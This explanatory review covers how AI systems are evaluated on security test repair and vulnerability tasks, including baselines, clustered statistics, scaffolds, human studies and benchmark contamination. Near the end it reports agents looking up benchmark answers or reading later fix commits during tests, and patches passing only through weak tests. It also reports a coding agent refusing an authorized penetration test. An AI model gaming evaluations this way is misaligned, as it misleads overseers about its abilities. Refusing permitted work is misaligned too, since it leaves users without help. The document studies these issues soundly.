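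The rules don't help when the code the editor examines doesn't contain the answer. If the other version also requires a weather station's name, the editor can detect that something is missing, but it has no rule for choosing a station. If `reading` keeps its name but reports an error for month 40 instead of returning -1, the test still compiles and fails only when it runs, so the editor has no error to mark.

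### How does TaRGET repair tests?

The first automatic test-repair tools also relied on rules and program analysis. *Unit Test Update through LLM-Driven Context Collection and Error-Type-Aware Refinement* (2025) traces the move from these tools to models fine-tuned on past repairs, and then to general-purpose language models. Yaraghi and colleagues built TaRGET by fine-tuning CodeT5+, an open model with 770 million parameters, on repairs that developers had made.

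TaRGET treats repair as a kind of translation. Its input is the broken test, with the lines that need changing marked, followed by the changes to the program that seem most relevant. Its output is the new version of the marked lines. If the weather program now needs a station, a correct output could be:

```java
assertEquals(-1, weather.reading(40, "Oslo"));
```

The examples come from TaRBench, a collection of 45,373 test repairs from 59 open-source Java projects. For each repair, the old test had to pass on the old program and fail on the new one, and the developers' updated test had to pass on the new one. The team trained TaRGET on 36,639 of the repairs and held out 7,103 of the more recent ones for the final evaluation.

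TaRGET reproduced the developers' repair exactly in 66.1% of those cases and produced a "plausible" repair, one that compiles and passes, in 80.0%. A simple rule that copies changes from the program into the test produced exact repairs in 10.8% and plausible ones in 13.8%. For a model fine-tuned on the broken tests without information about the program's changes, the rates were 28.7% and 55.9%, respectively.

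However, TaRGET's headline rates are closer to pass@40 than to pass@1, because it generated 40 candidates for each test and a case counted as a success if any of them worked. When Yaraghi and colleagues scored only the first candidate on 214 repairs from an older data set, TaRGET matched the developers' repair in 40.6% of cases, though some of the drop from the headline rates may come from the different tasks.

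TaRGET's input also identified which lines to change, whereas a developer normally has only an error message. In TaRBench, the lines where the error appeared exactly matched the lines that needed repair in only 50.1% of cases, and in 41.2% the two did not overlap at all.

TaRBench includes only repairs that change one continuous block of the test. In *Finding the Pivots to Repair Broken Source-Test Evolution Using LLMs*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 500 newer repairs from 15 Java projects, and 38.4% of them changed more than one block.

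The TaRGET team excluded 2,046 repairs that involved renamed classes or methods, because an IDE could probably handle them. TaRGET's scores therefore mostly describe harder repairs than simple renames, and a developer who used it for every broken test might see a higher success rate.

A study of security tests needs a stricter success rule than "the test passes", because a plausible repair can still be a bad one. For example, deleting the `assertEquals` line would make the weather program's test pass on every version, but the test would no longer check for the flaw.

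### The same job for four baselines

*Diffploit* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2025) used such a rule to compare IntelliJ IDEA, TaRGET, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Each received a test that demonstrates a known flaw in one version of a Java library and had to update the test to demonstrate the same flaw in another version.

Such tests help correct the public lists of affected versions that developers use to decide whether to upgrade. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Affected Versions Identification*, tried 12 tools that produce these lists automatically on 1,128 vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. None produced the exact list for more than 45.0% of the vulnerabilities. A working test is much stronger evidence that a version is affected than the output of these tools, but a test that doesn't work proves little, because the test itself may be faulty.

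Chen, Xue and colleagues started with a public data set of 102 Java CVEs, each with a test and a list of affected versions. They ran the tests on the listed versions and found 988 on which the test did not behave as expected. Some of these versions did not have the flaw. For one CVE, the list included 176 versions from before the flaw existed. Excluding the unaffected versions left 689 that needed an updated test, and each became a task. The 689 tasks come from only 30 of the 102 CVEs.

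Every system had five minutes per version. An updated test succeeded only if it triggered the expected check, in the same place and with the same visible result as on the original version, so deleting the check would count as a failure.

For the IDE baseline, the team applied IntelliJ's quick fixes and auto-import until no more changes were possible. When there were many suggestions, they tried the first five. They ran TaRGET with its published weights. They also tested the November 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o and the March 2025 update of DeepSeek-V3, both without fine-tuning. The fifth system, the team's own, gives DeepSeek-V3 more context and repeated attempts.

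| System | Tasks solved (of 689) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| IntelliJ IDEA | 156 | 22.6% |
| TaRGET | 222 | 32.2% |
| GPT-4o | 243 | 35.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 263 | 38.1% |
| The team's own system | 580 | 84.2% |

On these figures, TaRGET, a small model trained for a related job, is only 3 percentage points behind GPT-4o and 6 behind DeepSeek-V3, both large general-purpose models.

### Why 689 tasks are closer to 30

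Many of these tasks are almost the same problem. If a library renamed a method once, a single change to the test may make it work on dozens of older versions. A system may therefore solve all of those tasks or none, depending on whether it finds that change.

The paper's results for each CVE show this pattern clearly. Five CVEs supply 381 of the 689 tasks:

| CVE | Library | Tasks | IntelliJ IDEA | TaRGET | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
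|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2021-43797 | netty-codec-http | 86 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| CVE-2019-20444 | netty-codec-http | 71 | 65 | 65 | 1 | 65 |
| CVE-2019-16869 | netty-codec-http | 71 | 65 | 65 | 1 | 65 |
| CVE-2022-1848 | para-core | 84 | 21 | 0 | 84 | 23 |
| CVE-2016-7051 | jackson-dataformat-xml | 69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The other 25 | Various | 308 | 5 | 12 | 77 | 110 |

GPT-4o solved 80 of the 86 tasks for the first Netty CVE, and DeepSeek-V3 solved none. DeepSeek-V3 solved 65 of the 71 tasks for each of the next two, and GPT-4o solved one. Across all 30 CVEs, the four baselines produced 118 results, only five of which were success rates between 10% and 90%. The two Netty CVEs from 2019 have identical results for every system, so they may be effectively one problem.

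The three Netty CVEs in the table supply 228 tasks, a third of the total, and account for 210 of TaRGET's 222 successes. Of the remaining 461 tasks, TaRGET solved 12 (2.6%), IntelliJ 26 (5.6%), DeepSeek-V3 133 (28.9%) and GPT-4o 161 (34.9%).

Calculating a system's success rate for each CVE and then averaging the 30 rates gives every CVE equal weight, which reduces the influence of Netty.

| System | Share of tasks solved | Average rate per CVE | CVEs with every task solved | CVEs with no task solved |
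|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelliJ IDEA | 22.6% | 9% | 0 | 26 |
| TaRGET | 32.2% | 16% | 2 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35.2% | 31% | 7 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.1% | 44% | 11 | 16 |
| The team's own system | 84.2% | 75% | 21 | 7 |

The earlier near-tie is now a wide gap, with GPT-4o's average about twice TaRGET's and DeepSeek-V3's nearly three times TaRGET's. These averages count TaRGET as failing on the two CVEs where it could not run.

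The share of tasks solved matters to someone who has to update this exact collection of tests. For a security team that wants to know how well a tool will work on the next CVE, the average per CVE is more useful, because the next CVE probably won't be another Netty flaw with 80 versions to check.

A similar gap appears in the study of affected-version lists. The tool VCCFinder correctly identified 76.6% of the affected versions but got the complete list right for only 44.9% of the vulnerabilities. The image-processing program ImageMagick had about 172 affected versions per CVE, compared with 24 for the Linux kernel, so counting versions gives each ImageMagick flaw about seven times the weight of a Linux kernel flaw.

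Statisticians call groups of related results clusters. Clustering also makes a score less certain than the number of tasks suggests. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on cultural values in language models, gives a standard formula from the statistician Leslie Kish for estimating the loss:

```
design effect    = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)
effective sample = number of tasks / design effect
```

Here m is the average number of tasks per cluster, and ρ measures how alike the results within a cluster are. If ρ is 0, results for the same CVE are no more alike than results for different CVEs, and the effective sample is all 689 tasks. If ρ is 1, all tasks about the same CVE have the same result. With an average of 23 tasks per CVE, the design effect is 23 and the effective sample is 689/23, or about 30. A ρ of 0.9 gives an effective sample of about 33.

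The formula assumes clusters of similar size. Here the largest has 86 tasks and the two smallest have one each, which makes the share of tasks solved even less certain. If the tasks for each CVE were either all solved or all failed, that share would be about as uncertain as a score on 13 independent tasks.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors. A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score, and the clustered version accounts for related tasks. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one.

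Clustering has a larger effect here. The standard error of TaRGET's 32.2% is 1.8 percentage points if the tasks are treated as independent, but about 13 if they are clustered by CVE. The 6-point gap between TaRGET and DeepSeek-V3 has a clustered standard error of about 14 points, so the share of tasks solved is not enough to tell which is better.

Even these figures may be too small. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that the method needs about 50 clusters, but this study has 30. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns that standard methods can fail on small, clustered test sets and favours a Bayesian model that accounts for the clusters.

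A simpler check is a paired comparison like McNemar's test, with CVEs in place of tasks. DeepSeek-V3 beat TaRGET on ten CVEs, lost on one and tied on 19, which gives a p-value of about 0.01. GPT-4o beat TaRGET on eight CVEs and lost on three, which gives a p-value of about 0.23. This is fairly strong evidence that DeepSeek-V3 did better than TaRGET on this job, but GPT-4o's lead could easily be due to chance.

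### Two reporting problems

The paper's abstract says the team's own system beats TaRGET by 52.0% and IntelliJ IDEA by 61.6%, but these are percentage-point gaps (84.2 minus 32.2 and 84.2 minus 22.6). The results section explicitly calls the gap with TaRGET a "relative improvement of 51.0%", which is also one point lower than the abstract's figure.

The relative improvements are much larger. The system solved 580 tasks, 161% more than TaRGET's 222 and 272% more than IntelliJ's 156. The mistake makes the system's advantage look smaller than it was, and it could mislead anyone comparing the figure with a true relative improvement from another paper.

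In one experiment by Chen, Chen and colleagues, extra context raised the number of tests that a coding agent repaired from 12 to 20 out of 27. They avoid the confusion by reporting this as both a gain of 29.6 percentage points and a relative improvement of 66.7%. Their 95% interval for the gain, 11.1 to 48.1 points, treats the 27 cases as independent, even though they come from only six projects.

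The other problem in the *Diffploit* paper is that it reports 580 successes for its own system, while its figures for the 30 CVEs add up to 590, or 85.6%. The columns for all four baselines add up correctly. The paper marks one test as unreliable, but excluding its nine successes gives 581. According to the text, the system solved every task for 20 CVEs, but the column shows 21. A single wrong row could explain the mismatch, and a difference of ten tasks doesn't affect the ranking.

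### Was the comparison fair?

Neither of the two older tools was designed for this job. IntelliJ's quick fixes mainly correct errors that the editor can detect before the test runs, so they are of little use when the code compiles but behaves differently. They are still a useful baseline because any task they solve doesn't need a language model. Most tasks for the two Netty CVEs from 2019 are of this kind. IntelliJ solved 65 of 71 tasks on each, the same number as TaRGET and DeepSeek-V3.

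TaRGET was trained for something closer to this task, but it can rewrite only the body of a test function. Chen, Xue and colleagues report that 16 CVEs needed changes elsewhere, for example to the import lines or the build settings. Seven of the CVEs that their own system solved, covering 128 versions, needed no change to the test itself, so TaRGET could not have made those repairs.

TaRGET also learned a slightly different goal, turning failing tests into passing ones. Some of these security tests are supposed to fail a particular check when the flaw is present. If such a test passes on an affected version, something is wrong, but TaRGET may not detect anything to repair.

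The team couldn't get TaRGET to run on two of the CVEs. This has little effect on the comparison, because those CVEs supply only seven tasks and every other system failed all seven. Leaving them out raises TaRGET's average per CVE from 16% to 17% and DeepSeek-V3's from 44% to 47%.

Those seven failures may be partly due to the success rule. On both CVEs, the library produced a different error from the one the original test expected. Chen, Xue and colleagues acknowledge that the error indicated security-relevant behaviour, but they count it as a failure under their rule.

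TaRGET was also much smaller than the models it was compared with. Yaraghi and colleagues considered only models with fewer than a billion parameters, so that other teams could afford to train them. A modern large model fine-tuned on the same repairs might do far better. The comparison is evidence that one small test-repair model transfers poorly to security tests, but it provides little evidence about whether fine-tuning in general is worthwhile.

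The language models may also have had an advantage, because 28 of the 30 CVE numbers date from 2023 or earlier, so the flaws, the fixes and similar tests could have been in their training data. To check for this, the team tried five CVEs published between June and September 2025, after the release of their version of DeepSeek-V3. Their own system updated the test for 310 of 312 versions.

That check didn't include GPT-4o, plain DeepSeek-V3 or either of the older tools, so it can't show whether earlier exposure helped the language models beat TaRGET. The new tasks were also probably easier, since the system's success rate rose from 84% to 99%. One CVE supplied 192 of the 312 tasks, so clustering is a problem here as well.

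The study's clearest result is the gap between plain DeepSeek-V3 and the team's system, because both use the same model. The team's system did better on 13 CVEs and worse on one. The exception, CVE-2022-24197, is odd because plain DeepSeek-V3 solved all five tasks and the team's system solved none. Still, a split of 13 to one would be very unlikely if the extra context and attempts made no difference.

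### How do newer models do on similar tasks?

Newer models have been evaluated on two related tasks. For one, Chen, Chen and colleagues collected 500 repairs of ordinary tests, where the updated test must compile and pass. The table gives each model's success rate with only the failure message and with the fullest context that all three models received.

| Model | Failure message only | Fullest context |
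|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 69.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.6% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 23.0% | 60.2% |

For all three models, the gain from context is far larger than the gap between the best and worst model with the same context. A comparison can therefore seriously understate a general-purpose model's ability if the model receives little information about what changed. These tasks are also clustered, with three projects supplying 336 of the 500.

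*CrossPloit*, the set of security tests for Python web software, is closer to the Java task. Its 127 tasks come from 45 CVEs, with at most five per CVE, so no single flaw can dominate the total as the Netty flaws did. *CrossPloit* tested nine models in two scaffolds, with scores ranging from 10.2% for GPT-OSS-120b to 58.3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

The baseline there, an older tool adapted to the task, scored 8.7%. Like TaRGET in the Java study, it could change less than the systems it was compared with, and the team warns against reading too much into the gap. The success criteria also differed, because two people reviewed the agents' answers and could reject them, while the baseline only had to pass the automatic check. Each system ran once, so small differences between models may be noise.

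These scores cannot be compared directly with DeepSeek-V3's 38.1% on the Java tests, because the languages, tasks and success criteria differ. Neither newer study includes Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, and neither ran IntelliJ's quick fixes or TaRGET on its tasks. Current models' lead over those two tools is therefore still unmeasured.

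## How much changes when the same model gets tools, retries, training or a human partner?

On the Java security tests, DeepSeek-V3 solved 38.1% of the tasks by itself and 84.2% inside a system that gave it more context and repeated attempts. A model may therefore do much better or worse in another set-up than its zero-shot score suggests. Fine-tuning, tools, extra attempts and human help can all change the result, but many studies change several of these at once, which makes it hard to tell which ones mattered.

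### Does fine-tuning beat prompting?

*LLMs in Code Vulnerability Analysis* (Sultana, Afreen and Eisty, 2026) compared fine-tuning with zero-shot and few-shot prompting on ten small open-weight models. Nine had between 6.7 and 8 billion parameters, and the largest had 22 billion. The models judged whether C and C++ code was vulnerable, rated how severe a flaw was and how hard it would be to exploit, and wrote a fix. The researchers scored the first three tasks by F1. They scored the fixes by their similarity to the developers' own and did not run them.

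Fine-tuning beat prompting on average, but for three of the ten models a prompted version was slightly better at detecting vulnerabilities. The abstract therefore overstates the result when it says that fine-tuning won "uniformly" across all tasks and models.

| Detection F1 | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten models | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
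| CodeGemma-7B | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The gap was wider on the two rating tasks. Average F1 for the five model families was between 0.68 and 0.78 after fine-tuning, and between 0.20 and 0.42 with zero-shot prompts. Each task had three equally common ratings, so random guessing would score about 0.33. For the fixes, whether fine-tuning helped depends on the measure. Llama 3.1 with few-shot prompts had the best CodeBLEU score in the study, 0.37, but scored only 0.19 after fine-tuning.

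The comparison also favoured fine-tuning. The team kept commit messages (developers' notes on each change) in the fine-tuning data but removed them from the prompts. A message such as "add missing bounds check" would give the answer away. The detection data came from Big-Vul, which has many wrong labels, so a fine-tuned model may have partly learned how Big-Vul labels code.

Fine-tuning looks much less useful when the test data come from a different source than the training data. In *Calibration Without Comprehension*, Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026) fine-tuned three models, with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, on each of five public data sets. They tested the 15 resulting versions on 834 samples of Linux kernel code, half of them vulnerable and half fixed. The best version got 50.4% right, where guessing would get 50%. The best model without fine-tuning got 52.1%.

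Fine-tuning raised the score of the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, from 11.9% to between 40% and 50%, mostly by teaching it to answer. The untuned model had declined to give a verdict on most samples, which counted as errors, and the fine-tuned model's answers were no better than guesses. Llama 3.1 got worse in all five versions. DeepSeek-R1 also scored lower after fine-tuning, but the paper lists the untuned model at 7 billion parameters and the fine-tuned one at 32 billion, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

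Gemini 1.5 Flash, a commercial model from 2024, gained more from fine-tuning in *Exploring Automated Vulnerability Identification in JavaScript Code Using Large Language Models* (2026). Its accuracy at naming the type of flaw rose from 29% to 60%.

In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) compared six frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with a specialised model their company had built by training an open 80-billion-parameter model further on security material. On 150 functions in C, Java and Python, the specialised model reached an F1 of 0.873, ahead of OpenAI's Codex 5.3 at 0.833. The specialised model wrongly flagged 9.7% of the safe functions, while the frontier models flagged 15% to 46%.

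With 150 samples, a gap of 0.04 could easily be chance. The team also didn't test the 80-billion-parameter model without the extra training, so it's unclear how much the training added. These four studies support fine-tuning a small model for data like its training data, but none of them fine-tuned a leading 2026 model, so they don't show whether a frontier model would benefit.

### What does a specialised system add to a plain agent?

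Many research teams build elaborate security systems around a language model and report a high score, but some or all of that score may be due to the model itself. Dhakal and colleagues tried to separate the model's contribution from the system's by using plain agents, which are models in a general coding scaffold with nothing added for security.

The strongest plain agent in the study was Codex, which solved 70 of the 104 XBOW tasks in each pass with GPT-5. The study compared this result with the published scores of two specialised systems, MAPTA and PentestGPT V2. MAPTA divides the work among three roles, one of which checks the findings. PentestGPT V2 adds a memory, estimates of each task's difficulty, and a search over possible plans.

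| Model | Specialised system | Its published score | Codex, average single pass | Codex, solved in at least one of two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | MAPTA | 76.9% | 67.3% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | PentestGPT V2 | 85.0% | 79.8% | 88.5% |

The specialised systems lead by 9.6 and 5.2 percentage points. A rough calculation that treats the scores as separate samples of 104 tasks gives p-values of about 0.12 and 0.3, so either lead could be due to chance. A paired test might be more sensitive, but it needs the results for each task. Dhakal and colleagues did not rerun either system, and the budgets differed.

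Two passes of Codex match or beat one run of each specialised system, but they cost more. Two passes with GPT-5 cost about $55, while MAPTA's whole run cost $21.38. Tasks that Codex failed cost an average of $0.51, compared with $0.15 for tasks it solved, so a system that abandoned hopeless approaches sooner could save money even if it solved no more tasks.

MAPTA's lead also depends on which plain agent it is compared with. OpenCode and Pi, the other two agents, averaged 53% and 50% with GPT-5, at less than half of Codex's cost. Against Pi, the lead would be 27 points instead of 9.6. A research team could therefore nearly triple its system's apparent lead by choosing a weak baseline.

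Adding security advice to the prompt did not work as well as using a specialised system. Neither security prompt beat Codex's default prompt in either pass, and both cost about a sixth more.

Changing the model had a larger effect than using either specialised system. Codex's average rose from 67.3% with GPT-5 to 92.3% with GPT-5.5. The spending limit rose too, but GPT-5.5 solved 86% of the tasks without exceeding GPT-5's limit. It also used 44% fewer tokens over the two passes.

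PentestGPT V2 had scored 91% with Claude Opus 4.5, so a plain agent with a newer model scored slightly higher. Because the models were different, this doesn't show that the specialised design is useless. Dhakal and colleagues conclude that a specialised system should be compared with a plain agent that uses the same model, and that papers should report budgets. Ideally the budgets would also be equal, since a system with twice the budget may win for that reason alone.

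The study doesn't include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. XBOW may be too easy to show what a specialised system adds to these models, because GPT-5.5 already leaves only eight tasks unsolved per pass.

### Can a scaffold hold a model back?

Some specialised scaffolds do worse than a plain agent. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) ran four agents on 17 new tasks from a live capture-the-flag contest, in which players look for strings hidden in deliberately flawed systems. Each agent had up to three attempts per task.

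| Agent | Type | Solved with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Solved with Claude Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's unnamed assistant | Security | 12 | 3 |
| Claude Code | Plain | 11 | 3 |
| NYU agent | Security | 7 | 3 |
| Cybench agent | Security | 3 | 1 |

The two strongest agents let the model install the tools it needed, while the two weakest restricted it to a fixed set of tools or to unfamiliar versions of ordinary commands. The better scaffolds hardly helped the weaker Haiku model. Seventeen tasks are too few to distinguish a score of 12 from 11, but a drop from 11 to 3 with the same model is hard to dismiss as chance.

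The effect of a scaffold also depends on the task. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 in several scaffolds on a university's network, with the university's permission, and awarded points for the difficulty and severity of the flaws found. The team's own scaffold, ARTEMIS, scored 53.2, Codex 38.6 and CyAgent 19.4. On Cybench, a set of short capture-the-flag tasks, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% and CyAgent 45.9%, a difference the team attributes to chance.

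Running time may explain much of the gap on the network. Codex stopped in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while ARTEMIS worked for all ten hours that counted. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, refused the task and found nothing, so a score of zero doesn't always mean a model lacks the skill.

Switching between two general scaffolds made less difference in *SecProbe* (2026), a set of 353 security-repair tasks. The top model, GLM-5.3, passed 26.9% of runs with one scaffold and 28.3% with the other, and the models' ranking stayed broadly the same.

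### How much effort should testers spend?

Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, for example by improving its prompts and tools or giving it more attempts. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* explains that testers looking for dangerous capabilities need to measure the upper limit of what a model can do. A success shows that the model can do the task in at least one set-up, but a model that is capable of the task may still fail if the set-up is poor.

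The effect of the token budget is the easiest to measure. On its cyber tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the tokens allowed per attempt adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain takes more tokens than the last. If each doubling adds 5 points, going from 1 million tokens to 8 million adds 15 points, and gaining another 15 requires going to 64 million. A test with a small budget can therefore miss much of what a model can do.

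*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), by researchers at AISI, Oxford and Harvard, extended this work to software engineering, mathematics and medicine. It warns that small compute budgets can hide progress between models, because part of that progress is a better ability to use large budgets. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, extra budget helps most where agents can check their own work, for example by running code. On a medical benchmark, all models stopped improving within the standard budget.

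Spending more doesn't always help on security tasks either. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a much higher token limit barely raised one model's Cybench score, even though the model had run out of tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that spending more raised scores on Cybench but brought no meaningful gain on a defensive benchmark where agents investigate security incidents.

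Testers can't know in advance which kind of task they have, so they should try several budgets and publish the score at each one. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a specialised security model, says that a Cybench score without a stated budget "measures the budget as much as the model".

### Do people patch better with a model?

A model's score when it works alone also doesn't show how much it helps a developer. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) presents a plan for an experiment to measure this, along with results from a small pilot. In the pilot, eight PhD students with basic to intermediate Python skills each tried to repair four vulnerable programs, two with GPT-4o mini and two without. They had 20 minutes per program and could search the web either way.

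The students could run visible tests as often as they liked. The researchers also ran hidden security tests on each submitted patch. A patch that passed the visible functional tests but failed any security test was a "fake fix". In the weather program, for example, a patch that rejects month 40 but still accepts month 41 could pass a visible test and fail a hidden one.

| Result (16 submissions each) | Without a model | With GPT-4o mini |
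|---|---|---|
| Average time | 15.6 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Passed the functional tests | 9 | 8 |
| Passed all the security tests | 7 | 8 |
| Fake fixes | 2 | 0 |
| Ran out of time | 5 | 7 |

Biolo and colleagues expected people to work faster with the model but submit more fake fixes. In the pilot, both of the fake fixes among the 32 submissions came from the group without a model. That difference is not statistically significant, because chance alone would put both in that group about a quarter of the time.

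The average times include timeouts. If each timeout counts as 20 minutes, the remaining submissions took about 9 minutes on average with the model and 14 without it. The model may have helped a lot when it helped at all, though this could also be noise. Participants said they knew little about the underlying flaws and trusted the model's output with little checking.

The main study should be more informative. It will recruit 60 freelance developers, give them 30 minutes per program and add two newer models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to GPT-4o mini. Until its results appear, this project has no good evidence that a model makes human patching better or worse.

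Earlier studies with human participants had mixed results, and all used models that are now old. Biolo and colleagues summarise one with 58 participants that found only marginal differences in security on a C task. In another they summarise, with 25 participants, GitHub's Copilot assistant improved security on the harder of two problems. In a third study, 17 professional developers tried a tool that detected and repaired flaws in their own companies' code. Only 25% of its fixes were useful without significant problems.

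The contest that Tang and colleagues studied gives newer evidence, though its tasks involved breaking into systems and solving puzzles instead of patching. They gave 41 participants a chat assistant that used the same Claude models as the agents. The company's agent, working alone with Sonnet 4.5, would have come second among the human teams. Participants with a lot of AI experience succeeded in 62% of their exchanges with the assistant, and those with little in 27%. Participants of all skill levels usually ran the assistant's suggested commands immediately and rejected fewer than 1% of them.

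Tang and colleagues conclude that people were often the bottleneck, because they wrote poor prompts and left out context. But when the agent's developers returned to the five tasks it had failed and gave it occasional guidance, it solved two more, enough for first place. Nobody gave the agent another try at those tasks without help, so some of the gain could have come from the extra attempt.

### Which baseline supports which claim?

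Human baselines vary as much as software ones. Lin, Jones and colleagues recruited ten security professionals, whose scores on the university network ranged from 25.4 to 111.4. GPT-5 beat five of them with the ARTEMIS scaffold, two with Codex and none with CyAgent. Whether GPT-5 outperformed an expert therefore depended on both the scaffold and the expert.

Other comparisons with experts rest partly on estimates. AISI rates its cyber tasks by how long an expert would need, but it has timed people on only a little over a third of them. Evidence on novices can be even more limited. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compares a single novice who used an AI agent with 29 earlier contestants, so it can't separate the agent's help from the novice's own talent.

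The table gives the claim that a fair win over each baseline can support.

| Baseline | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based tool, such as an IDE quick fix | The model solves tasks that cheap, predictable rules can't | Whether a much smaller model would do as well |
| Specialised model, such as TaRGET | The general-purpose model is a better choice than that specialised model for these tasks | Whether a newer or larger specialised model would win |
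| Older model in the same set-up | Models have improved at this task | Whether the newer model is good enough to use |
| Plain agent with the same model and budget | The specialised system's design adds something | Which part of the design helps |
| Human novices, with and without the model | The model helps beginners do this task | Whether experts would benefit too |
| Human experts with the same tasks and time | The model matches professionals on these tasks | Whether it could do the rest of their job |

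## Could the model have seen the answers?

A model can beat any of these baselines by reproducing a memorized answer or looking it up. A high score is then only weak evidence of skill at security work.

### How answers reach a model

Suppose the weather program is a public project whose developers fixed `reading` in 2023. They added the bounds check, wrote a test for month 40, and published an advisory telling users to upgrade. All three may well be in the training data of a model trained in 2025. If a researcher gives that model the 2022 version and asks for a repair, it may simply reproduce the corrected function.

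Contamination means that test tasks or their answers appear in a model's training data. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in six widely used sets of bugs. More than 85% of the projects the bugs came from appear in The Stack v2, a large public collection of training code. More than half of the fixes were still present in recent copies of the projects, which AI companies tend to train on.

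The risk that a model has seen the answers is especially high for CVE-based tasks because their solutions are public. Developers publish fixes so that users can protect themselves, and researchers choose CVEs because each comes with a known fix to check a model's answer against.

A benchmark's publication date can be a misleading guide to whether a model has seen the answers. *Repairing vulnerabilities without invisible hands* (Camporese and Massacci, 2025) gives the example of PrimeVul. Its data had been online since March 2024, and the fixes in it are older still, so GPT-4o mini may have seen them even though the PrimeVul paper appeared at a conference in May 2025, long after the model came out.

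A model can also find the answer during the test, even if the bug is newer than its training data. An agent with internet access can search for the advisory. If the test environment includes the project's full version history, the agent can read the later change that fixed the bug. Six of the benchmarks that Le and colleagues surveyed leave that history in place, and none blocks internet access at the network level.

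### How often does it happen?

In the best-known early audit, *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) read 251 patches that SWE-agent with GPT-4 had written for SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 problems from Python projects. All 251 had passed every test. For 82 (32.7%), the problem report or its comments already contained the solution. Another 78 (31.1%) were wrong, incomplete or in the wrong place, and had passed only because the tests were weak.

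That left 91 sound patches and cut the score from 12.47% to 3.97%. Elsewhere the paper gives a score of 5.49%, apparently because it subtracts the 160 suspicious patches from all 286 that the leaderboard had counted. Those 286 include 35 without a log confirming that every test passed.

Those figures are now out of date, but weak tests remained a problem. *SWE-ABS* (2026) applied stronger tests to 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of 500 problems, and rejected 19.8% of the patches. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on that subset. According to Research & Development World, OpenAI's audit found flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it examined.

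Wu and colleagues estimated how much contamination raises scores on the same subset. They tested whether each model could complete distinctive phrases from a project, a sign that its training data included the project. They also checked whether the fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff, the date of its latest training data. Removing the tasks flagged by both checks lowered scores by 42.5% of their original value for a 2023 model, but by only 5.2% for the best 2025 system.

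Even the 5.2% drop probably overstates the effect of memory, because the 174 tasks that remained for that system include a larger share of hard ones. Its score fell from 78.8% to 74.7%, but it would have fallen to 76.3% even if the system had kept its original success rate at each level of difficulty.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' patches with the developers' fixes on SEC-bench, a set of 300 security repairs in C and C++. On average, 25% of the agents' patches were extremely similar to the developers' fixes. The same models produced fewer of these near-copies without an agent scaffold. Shen and colleagues suggest that the extra code an agent reads helps the model recall the fix.

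A better understanding of the code could also explain this, since it would help an agent put the right check in the right place more often. Many competent programmers would repair `reading` with the same line, so similarity alone can't prove that the model remembered the fix.

*AgenticRepair* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion on the same benchmark. None of its 298 patches exactly matched the official fix, and the average overlap in changed lines was only 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. But this measure can miss a copied repair that has a new comment or a differently worded error message, whereas the measure in *PatchBench* ignores such differences. Neither study can show whether a model remembered a fix or produced it because it was obvious.

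Copying during the test leaves clearer evidence because the agent's log records it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched its past test logs for such cases and had people confirm them. NIST reports that agents looked up the answer in at least 0.3% of runs on the capture-the-flag set Cybench and 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. On Cybench, only o3 and GPT-5 succeeded this way.

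The rate can be much higher elsewhere. NIST cites a finding by Scale AI that blocking one website that hosts many benchmarks lowered models' scores by about 15%.

### Tasks newer than the training cutoff

To guard against this, researchers can test the model only on vulnerabilities that became public after its training cutoff. They can also compare scores on older and newer tasks, since a drop on the newer ones would suggest that recall had raised the older scores.

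The drops in security tests are small or absent. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), an agent without internet access reproduced 28 of 58 Linux kernel flaws (48.3%) from before its model's cutoff and 19 of 42 (45.2%) from after it. With more reasoning effort, the rates were 58.6% and 52.4%. Both gaps are in the direction we would expect if the model remembered answers, but with so few cases, even a gap of nearly 20 points could be due to chance.

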